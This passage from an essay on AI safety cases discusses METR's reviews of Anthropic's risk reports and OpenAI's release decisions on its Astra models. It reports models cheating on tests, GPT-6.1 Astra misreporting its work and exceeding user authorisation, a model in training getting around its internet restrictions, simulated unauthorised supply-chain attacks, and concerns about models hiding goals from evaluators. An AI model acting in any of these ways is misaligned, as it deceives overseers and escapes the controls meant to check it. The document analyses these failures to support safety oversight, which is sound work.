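Three significant problems remained in the final version. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to conceal a bad motive without reasoning about it in writing, so its difficulty in hiding complex reasoning didn't rule out such a motive. The model might also recognise a test without reasoning about it, which made the alignment tests less informative. Finally, Anthropic hadn't explained how complex some kinds of sabotage would have to be, mainly data poisoning and targeted sabotage of safety research. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether a model that fails at complex tasks would also fail at sabotage. C4 in the argument about M leaves a similar question open.

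METR also objected to some of the evidence. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it would be unreliable at complex work, but METR thought the two were barely related. Anthropic had also tested its auditing methods on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and the auditors caught the misbehaviour. METR pointed out that the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so catching it was weak evidence that the auditors would notice something subtle.

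Even so, METR thought the evidence for the most important parts of the report was rigorous enough to support the conclusion. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. Anthropic addressed many of them, and the final review lists 3 significant and 9 minor problems, some of them new. METR's confidence came partly from Opus 4's limited capabilities, which Anthropic could not rely on for long.

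### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic said its most capable model could do a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours, though not fully reliably. The new sabotage report therefore depended more on what the model was inclined to do. It again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates the four claims behind that conclusion.

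| Claim | Rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant problems | Uncertain |
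| 4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm easily under the existing security and monitoring | Significant problems | Agree |

Claim 2 only reports what the assessment found. A model that could hide its goals would produce the same result, so the assessment is reassuring only if claim 3 is true, which METR was uncertain about.

One reason was evaluation awareness. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise, but had not studied in depth how recognising them affected its behaviour. The other reason was that the assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour. METR's own examples include 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on tests of how long a task it could complete, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way. In another set of long software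 tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR's reasoning resembles the estimate of fallacies from two reviewers' lists. If outsiders find behaviour that the assessment missed, there is probably more that both missed.

METR's second major objection was that the report contained very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was a small staff survey, which Anthropic reused in its Risk Report. Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks, and it had not used strong elicitation, such as fine-tuning, to find out how well the model could hide its reasoning.

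Anthropic also told METR privately about methodological problems with a test of how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic said the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

The pilot report's argument depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, because another developer might have weaker safeguards and give the model more opportunities for sabotage. METR also found that the new report had dropped this condition, and wanted it restored.

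METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR then removed two significant and six minor problems from its review. One of the significant problems was that Anthropic had considered how reinforcement learning might produce bad goals but not how earlier stages of training might. METR also went from "mostly" agreeing with claim 1 to agreeing with it. Both major objections remained, because answering them would have required new experiments.

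METR accepted the conclusion about sabotage, but said its confidence came partly from the weeks of public use Opus 4.6 had already had without a major incident or a dramatic new display of capability.

### The argument about automated research

The February 2026 Risk Report covers four kinds of catastrophic risk, and METR's third review is about one of them, automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic worries that AI could greatly speed up progress in a technical field. That progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries if people controlled it, or the AI could cause the catastrophe itself if it had dangerous goals of its own.

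Anthropic rated this risk "very low". Its argument, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes it, can be drawn as a tree in which a hollow diamond marks a claim that has no support. The argument depends on R5, which does not appear in Anthropic's report.

- R1. Automated R&D by Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models poses a very low risk of catastrophe, whatever the field.
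  - R2. Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating AI research.
    - Evidence: internal monitoring for signs that AI progress is accelerating.
    - R3. Three months of modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools would not make Opus 4.6 a replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
      - Evidence: a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.
  - R4. A model that cannot automate AI research cannot automate research in other dangerous fields either. ◇
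  - R5. A model that cannot fully automate research cannot speed it up enough to cause a catastrophe. ◇

The step from R3 to R2 is reasonable. Replacing one entry-level researcher should be easier than automating all of AI research, so a model that can't do the first is very unlikely to do the second. But R3 depended mainly on the survey, because Opus 4.6 was already too good for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to measure its limits.

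The claims also vary in strength. In the summary of the Risk Report, Anthropic says the model is "far from" full automation and the risk is "very low". In the passage METR quotes from the body, Anthropic says the model is not "at (or very close to)" that point and that this is enough to consider the risk "low for the time being". A model could be some distance from full automation without being far from it, so evidence for the claim in the body doesn't establish the claim in the summary.

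### A survey of 16 employees

The most important question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)."

An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. If all 16 employees believed the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. Asking 1,600 people the same question wouldn't have solved this problem, so METR treats the small sample as a minor problem and the choice of answers as a significant one. It suggests adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

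At first, three of the 16 participants said that a replacement was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

That statement was inaccurate because one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) says that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate report would have said that fifteen participants put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer. METR had missed this too, writing in its March review that all five had changed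 their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise only after Anthropic shared more details.

Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, to check whether they had misunderstood the question. Such checks are sensible, but if any of the other eleven had misunderstood it in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out, so the corrections could only make the model look less capable. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

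The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and its opening lines told staff that their answers would be a main input to Anthropic's decision on whether the model required that safety level. The table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this wording a minor problem. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work, which it had learned from its own controlled trials with software developers. It especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might achieve.

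### Two claims without an argument

Anthropic described AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields but gave no explicit argument for this (R4). METR thinks the claim is probably right and suggests evidence that could support it, such as comparisons of AI and expert performance in several fields, controlled trials, or accounts from experts who have tried to automate their own work. In fields where models are still very weak, ordinary benchmark scores might be enough.

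R4 is fairly plausible for biology, where much of the work happens in a laboratory. It is less obvious for cybersecurity, which is also mostly computer work. A model that is poor at choosing research questions might still be very good at finding flaws in software. METR did not investigate the comparison in depth because it lacks expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

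R5 is missing because Anthropic considered only full automation. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the overall direction. As an invented example, suppose a research project takes 20 weeks, including two that people spend deciding what to do. If AI cuts the other 18 weeks to one, the project takes three weeks and research moves almost seven times as fast. R2 would still be true, since the model couldn't do the research without people, but the danger Anthropic describes could still arise.

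The survey could not have revealed this, because a model with poor judgement might fail as a replacement for a junior researcher yet save that researcher most of the working week. Anthropic's monitoring for acceleration is more relevant, but it can detect a change only after it has begun. METR recommends adding measures that might give earlier warning, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency (how much computing power it takes to reach a given result) or in spending on the various inputs to AI research.

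### Accepting the conclusion but not the evidence

METR's ratings for the section show where it thought the argument failed. The ratings come from the updated review, which assumes that Anthropic will correct its account of the survey.

| Claim | Information | Rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Sufficient | Significant problems | Agree |
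| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Not applicable | Significant problems | Uncertain |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models poses a very low risk of catastrophe, whatever the field | Sufficient | Significant problems | Agree |
| The same would be true of the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices | Not applicable | Sufficient | Agree |
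| If Anthropic becomes less confident that the model lacks this ability, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Not applicable | Sufficient | Agree |

METR agreed with Anthropic about what Opus 4.6 could do and that the risk was very low, but was uncertain whether the first claim established the second. METR had other reasons to believe the risk was very low, including its own measurements of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete and early results from another test, MirrorCode. By then, people had also been using the model for months, and METR knew of no credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous scientific field.

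Anthropic had privately given METR further evidence, including an analysis of how staff used the model, its scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, and examples of its mistakes. METR found this evidence meaningful but still needed evidence from outside Anthropic to conclude that the risk was very low. If it had to rely only on the original report, it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. Without the outside evidence, it would also have asked Anthropic for much more information and rated some of the problems critical if the answers were not good enough.

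The lack of reports is stronger evidence if such a report would be likely were Opus 4.6 to have the capability. A company that used a public model to automate a whole field would probably tell investors, and competitors would soon try the same. A government or criminal group would have good reason to keep quiet. A lab that merely worked several times faster might not attract much attention, so this evidence is weaker for R5 than for R2.

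Evidence from public use also can't support the decision to release a model, because that evidence doesn't exist until after the release. The developer has to decide using the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate.

### What Anthropic agreed to change

METR shared two versions of its review with Anthropic on April 27, one of the report as it stood and another that anticipated revisions. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one person had never directly answered the survey question, and to describe the assumed scaffolding improvements as "modest", as the survey had. Omitting that word had made the result sound slightly stronger by implying that staff had ruled out larger improvements too.

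These corrections made Anthropic's account of its evidence more accurate but added no evidence. They removed one significant and one minor problem, leaving four significant and three minor ones. Two claims still had no supporting argument, and the survey still could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance.

### What the reviewers could not check

Much of the evidence about automated research is not public, including Anthropic's internal tests, its monitoring and the full survey. METR saw some of this material but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. For the two sabotage reports, METR had compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found the redactions largely justified. In both cases, the public has to trust METR's description of what it saw.

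METR in turn has to trust Anthropic. For the pilot, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but interviewed only one before publication. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power went into training Opus 4 than earlier models. These estimates helped to rule out a dramatic jump in capability.

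Anthropic could also have stopped METR from publishing the two 2026 reviews, because a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit them for approval. This was mainly so that Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but it also gave Anthropic a general veto, which it did not use. METR reworded its description of one minor problem in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and the May review needed no redactions. Because Anthropic let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, people would at least have noticed if one never appeared. But a reviewer that needs the developer's permission to publish has a reason to soften its criticism, and readers can't tell whether it has. METR wants Anthropic's control over future reviews to be limited to redactions.

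METR got better terms for a separate project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR wrote the assessment itself, so it did not have to start from a developer's argument.

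All three reviews also came too late to influence a release. METR began its official review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on February 11, the same day Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covered the report's findings. METR began reviewing the section on automated research on March 6 and published its review in May. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review covered.

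### Reviews of newer models

Anthropic wrote a separate risk report for Mythos Preview in April and said it would show the redacted text to some external reviewers. METR does not appear to have published a review of it by mid-year. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions reviews of company risk assessments but names only the one about automated research.

Anthropic did address acceleration short of full automation in the system card for Mythos Preview. According to a digest of the card by hugobowne, in *Section 2*, Anthropic found that its models' scores on a capability index had begun to rise between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast as before, depending on the date it chose as the turning point. It gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused this:

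- It could trace the gains to advances made by human researchers.
- The measurement reflected earlier models, not Mythos Preview.
- Making staff about four times as productive would not make progress four times as fast.
- Early claims that AI had produced large gains had not held up when Anthropic investigated them.

The February report had no argument for R5, and this is the beginning of one. But if the measurement reflects only earlier models, it can't show that Mythos Preview won't accelerate research. METR and the research organisation Epoch AI also tested the model before release. It rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two.

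Anthropic published its next company-wide Risk Report in August. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the risk from automated research "stays at" low, though February's summary had called it very low. The post adds that Anthropic expressed less confidence this time because its best task-based tests could no longer measure the models' limits. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to carry out research was accelerating.

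No outside body had reviewed the August report when it appeared. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's policy only commits the company to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can ask for an external review but had not done so. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) thinks the Trust should at least ask for one next time.

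MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's claims about biological and chemical weapons using only public evidence. It agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably could not replace the experts needed to develop a new weapon. But it noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the tests run by people, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also estimated that human participants in the RNA design test had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model, so the model's score may understate its ability. MCNAIR found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to check its conclusion about replacing experts before release, although outsiders had tested the model for other risks.

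MCNAIR recommends the arrangement that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had for a recent Anthropic Risk Report. SecureBio could see all the non-public data behind the judgement, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. It says it discloses any funding it receives for such work and states publicly when it had too little access to a model to assess it properly.

Even full access to the data behind an argument might not reveal that a protection is switched off. The August report disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In February,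 while the classifiers were off on those platforms, Anthropic had listed real-time classifiers among its protections and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. METR had not reviewed that part of the report. To find the gap, a reviewer would have needed a list of every way people could reach the models, and logs showing whether the classifiers were running on each one.

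## What can a developer do when evidence is missing at the time of decision?

If a reviewer finds a gap in a model's safety case a month before the planned release, the developer has five options. It can run the missing test, assume that the model has the dangerous capability, narrow the release, hold the release, or openly accept the remaining risk. These options change different parts of the safety case, so a response that addresses one gap may not address another.

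### Five ways to change the argument

The developer can run the missing test, which adds evidence without changing the claims. M's testers could probably test C6, the claim that they drew out M's best performance, in a few weeks by fine-tuning M on similar tasks and repeating the 60 problems. C4 would take longer, because it needs a laboratory study with volunteers. In both cases, the developer has to be willing to get a bad result. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that if dangerous behaviour stops a release, companies have a reason not to run their models on tasks where the models might misbehave.

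If the developer assumes that M can help an attacker, it drops C3 and the three claims beneath it, and no longer has to show that the laboratory problems are good proxies. Instead, it has to show that its protections work, so this option is quick only for a developer that has already tested them. The assumption also has to specify a level of capability. Assuming that M can help a novice make a known pathogen leaves open whether M could help an expert make a new one.

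The developer can narrow the release, which changes the top claim. Instead of offering M to the public, it might offer M to forty university laboratories whose identities it has checked. The developer can then mostly leave the anonymous novice out of the threat model, but it has to show that the checks work and that customers don't share accounts. This is close to normal practice in safety engineering. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers usually argue that a system is safe when people use it as intended, in the conditions it was designed for. The approach works less well for an AI agent that ignores the limits of its task, because those limits are part of the argument.

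A developer that delays the release doesn't need to establish the top claim yet. It still needs an argument for whatever it continues to do with M, such as training it further or letting employees use it. Delaying adds no evidence by itself, so the developer will be in the same position a month later unless someone runs tests in the meantime.

The last option is for the developer to go ahead without the evidence, but state that C4 has no support, describe what could happen if C4 is false, and name the person who made the decision. This is better than what BAE Systems did with the Nimrod, when it left hazards open and presented the task as complete. But admitting the gap doesn't strengthen the argument, and the people who would suffer from a mistake usually have no say in the decision.

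| Kind of gap | Example for M | Suitable response | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer could run the test before the decision | Testers tried prompts for only two days | Run the test | The result may count against release |
| The test would take months, or the model is too good for the existing tests | No study links the proxy tasks to laboratory work | Assume the capability, and narrow or hold the release until the protections pass their own tests | Whether the protections work |
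| The evidence covers some users or uses only | The red team imitated novices, but experts will have access too | Narrow the release to the cases covered | Whether the limits hold in practice |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | M solves 45 of the 60 problems | Drop the claim and argue from protections, or hold the release | Whether any other argument works |
| Nobody knows how to get the evidence | The list of threat models may be incomplete | Accept the risk openly if the worst plausible harm is tolerable, and otherwise hold | The risk itself |

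OpenAI used several of these responses in 2026, sometimes for the same model.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: assuming the capability

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, training them to respond safely to harmful requests and adding layers of protection, according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released the following February, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, which it had not done for any earlier launch.

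OpenAI had not established that GPT-5.3-Codex met the High threshold, but it was not confident enough to say that the model fell short, so it treated the model as High as a precaution. The Preparedness Framework leaves that choice to the company's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. If the model was below the threshold, the precaution cost OpenAI some money and may have kept some users from getting legitimate help with security work. If the model was above it, the protections were already in place on the day of release. This difference in consequences is a good reason to assume that a model meets the threshold whenever the evidence is close.

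OpenAI still needed an inability argument after assuming that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. A model at the Critical level needs stronger protections than a High one, so OpenAI had to believe that the model was below Critical. Treating a model as High moves the inability argument up one level, where the developer usually has more room for error, though OpenAI no longer had that room six months later.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "may" to Critical

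On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined from internal evaluations that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Although it did not know whether Astra had them, the company had to act before release because the framework also covers Critical models during development. It paused internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

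OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. By August 18, some of the model's training and evaluation met the new standards, but OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of other workloads to more secure systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI extended to all of Astra's work with tools. When a monitor raises an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, missing evidence is a reason to pause, as it should be in a safety case.

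In early September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. It said that Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities and develop ways to attack secure systems without a person directing each step, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This settled the question about capability, though not as OpenAI had hoped. OpenAI then released Astra to customers but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

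It was less clear whether these limits were enough. OpenAI's leadership made that judgement too, and a reviewer had no revised Preparedness Framework to check it against. The limits also deal mainly with malicious users, and restricting who can ask Astra for an attack does little to prevent attacks that Astra starts without being asked. AISI found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people then install.

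### GPT-6.1 Astra: holding the release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on September 28 that it would not, because the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went beyond what the user had authorised, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

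In a possibly related improvement, the model was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Pushing through obstacles is useful except when the obstacle is a missing permission. Jain said the right balance was hard to find and that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

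OpenAI knew that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved deceptively but not why, and it planned to investigate. It intended to keep the same base model and train it further with rewards for the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. A developer that doesn't know the cause can't be sure that further training removes the deception, since the model might only learn to hide it better. A safety case for the successor would need evidence that the training had removed the deception rather than hidden it.

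The published accounts attribute the decision to the company but don't name the person who made it or give a figure for the bar. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework are for capabilities such as cyber offence, so no one could have used them to decide how much deception was too much. Narrowing the release to trusted customers would also have been a poor answer, because a model that exceeds its authorisation could do so for them as easily as for anyone else.

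### Safety cases for training runs

On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines on what a developer should document before it starts or continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says such documentation should now be required and would "ideally" amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration that it is building towards, so the required documents may fall short of one.

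The documents should cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment training.** People and AI agents check the training data and repair tasks that a model could cheat on. The developer tracks whether the model recognises tests and sets a level at which this blocks the run. Automated graders don't see the model's chain of thought, so training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning.
- **Containment.** Teams keep attacking the sandboxes and the systems around them to find ways out. The developer stores records of what its agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
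- **Monitoring.** A live system catches known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how these documents are reviewed. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument, writes a dissent and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The argument then goes to the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the training run.

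With three separate vetoes, one person's doubt about missing evidence is enough to stop the run. The protection is weaker if all three people have the same incentives. The guidelines try to change those incentives by holding the leaders who run the training accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management.

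Auditors should also get enough access to check the argument. The developer should have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, invalidates the argument. IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI was already putting the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them.

thezvi calls the full version a good list of aspirations that would leave OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of the objections is to the severity scale for incidents. thezvi would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a protection stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. Otherwise, a developer could report a clean record for a model that kept trying.

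### Reviews at each stage

In its November 18 post about the safety reviews between stages, OpenAI says it is least sure of a model's alignment during training, so at that stage it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access. As the model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the software around it.

If the evidence of alignment is thin, the developer can keep the model in the sandbox, where the safety argument depends less on alignment, while researchers collect more evidence. Moving from the sandbox to internal use is a large step, because employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The review before that step therefore deserves as much care as the one before release.

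The same account gives a measured shutdown time, which arguments about protections often lack. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that figure excludes the time people take to give the order. On September 20, a monitor raised an alert 15 minutes after a model in training got around its internet restrictions, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A developer claiming that it could stop a dangerous model quickly should base the claim on the two and a half hours rather than the 35 seconds until it has shown that its staff now decide faster.

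OpenAI says little about who has to approve a model at each review. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether a team could move a model forward without involving either group.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a complete safety case for a frontier model. Anthropic's risk reports come closest. Outsiders may get to see parts of OpenAI's reasoning. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four independent assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) whose work is meant to complement its safety cases.

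Apollo's part resembles a branch of a safety case. Apollo will assess four claims: training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, strong tests don't bring out subversion, the model has not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Apollo plans to publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

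### Why waiting is hard

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models in September 2026, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. At that rate, a company could release several models before an assessor finished with the first. Reviewers can save time by reusing parts of an earlier argument, but only where someone has shown that the new model doesn't differ in a way that matters.

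The problem is older than these models. According to reports in April 2025, OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who ran its preparedness work, said automation had helped the company find "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automation can speed up tests that software can grade, but it helps much less with a study that needs human volunteers, such as the one C4 needs.

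Waiting is also expensive. OpenAI said that its stricter security in August caused significant costs and delays to its research. The new monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing used by the models it covers.

Pausing can also put a developer behind its competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and evaluation at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI argues that common standards would remove the disadvantage for developers that take more precautions. In February, Anthropic dropped its own unconditional pledge to pause. It later delayed training new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to safety incidents. Both companies have therefore shown that they can wait briefly, but six weeks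 is shorter than most of the studies needed to fill the gaps in a safety case.

People inside the companies may feel these pressures most. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, including the system card for Astra, and resigned in protest. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson thinks AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that rules won't be enough without a stronger safety culture. He is one former employee, but few people were better placed to see how OpenAI assembled its evidence before a release.

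### Will developers produce strong safety cases in time?

Under one proposal, a company could deploy a model only after convincing outside auditors that it was safe, and would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement calls about complicated arguments while the companies pressed to continue. Westover expects that they would approve dangerous models, and that the companies would carry on as before with "a stamp of approval".

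Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, supports the first part of this from the engineers' side, arguing that anyone who applies their methods to a highly capable AI soon runs into unsolved scientific problems about how such systems behave. AISI also gives it some support in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), saying that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. It proposes to work with the companies on better practices, which could later inform formal standards. Westover would answer that there isn't time, and that slowing down should come first.

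However, Westover's conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because auditors who applied the rule honestly would refuse every dangerous model if nobody could make a compelling case. The argument therefore depends on auditors giving way to pressure from the companies. The same pressure would affect Westover's preferred rules, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, or a cap on the computing power spent on it. Those rules still have an advantage, because an inspector can check a model's age or a computing budget much more easily than the strength of an argument. The two approaches are also compatible, since a mandatory delay would give developers time to run the tests that a safety case needs.

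The other objection is that safety cases cover too little. Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the method for building it, even if the company never releases it. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this by requiring, before training, an argument that covers containment. How well this answers the objection depends on how seriously developers take security against intruders, which is a different problem from containing the model.

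OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against Westover's pessimism. The company cancelled the launch of a more capable model the day before its developer conference because of alignment tests. Greenblatt worried about tests that wouldn't change anyone's plans if the model failed, and these tests changed OpenAI's. But OpenAI had clear evidence of a problem, while Westover is worried about models that are dangerous even though the tests find nothing alarming. OpenAI also lost relatively little by cancelling, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and could reuse the base model. A company doesn't need a safety case to withdraw a product that misleads its customers, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

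The August decision on GPT-6 Astra is a closer test, because OpenAI stopped work over a capability it only suspected, even though stopping was a significant sacrifice. It then confirmed the capability and began releasing the model, with restrictions, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI may have had good evidence by then that the restrictions were sufficient, but it has not published an argument that would let others check.

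## Which evidence do safety cases leave out, and could they include it?

A published argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra could have been sound and still left out much of what OpenAI knew about the model. Developers habitually leave out some evidence they could easily include, such as records of how they trained a model. Other evidence is harder to include, because a safety case consists of claims about one system that somebody has to state in advance and then support. The people deciding whether to release the model have to get that evidence some other way or decide without it.

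### Design, training and organisation

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests of the finished model. They point out that Clymer and colleagues designed their framework for deployment decisions and only mention that developers could adapt it to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues think no other safety-critical industry would accept an argument that ignored earlier decisions.

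They also think this narrow focus undermines the reason for using safety cases. Buhl et al. and Clymer et al. justify the method by its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If AI developers copy only part of what those industries do, that experience gives little reason to expect the method to work for AI.

Early design decisions can determine which tests and protections will work later, even if AI developers have to rely more on tests than other engineers do. An engineer can calculate from the design of an engine blade roughly when it will break, but nobody can calculate from M's training data what M will say. Feakins and colleagues suggest that managers consider the risks of a new architecture before anyone builds it, such as one that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI faced a similar trade-off with Astra. If it had begun a safety case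 at the design stage, it would have had to explain what would make up for weaker chain-of-thought monitoring. Once Astra was finished, OpenAI could no longer change the architecture without training another model.

Habli and colleagues give an example of training evidence that works well in a safety case. Researchers used reinforcement learning to build a system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in dose can cause serious harm, including cardiac arrhythmias. The first version recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers then gave the model information about relative changes in dose and added a penalty to its training objective:

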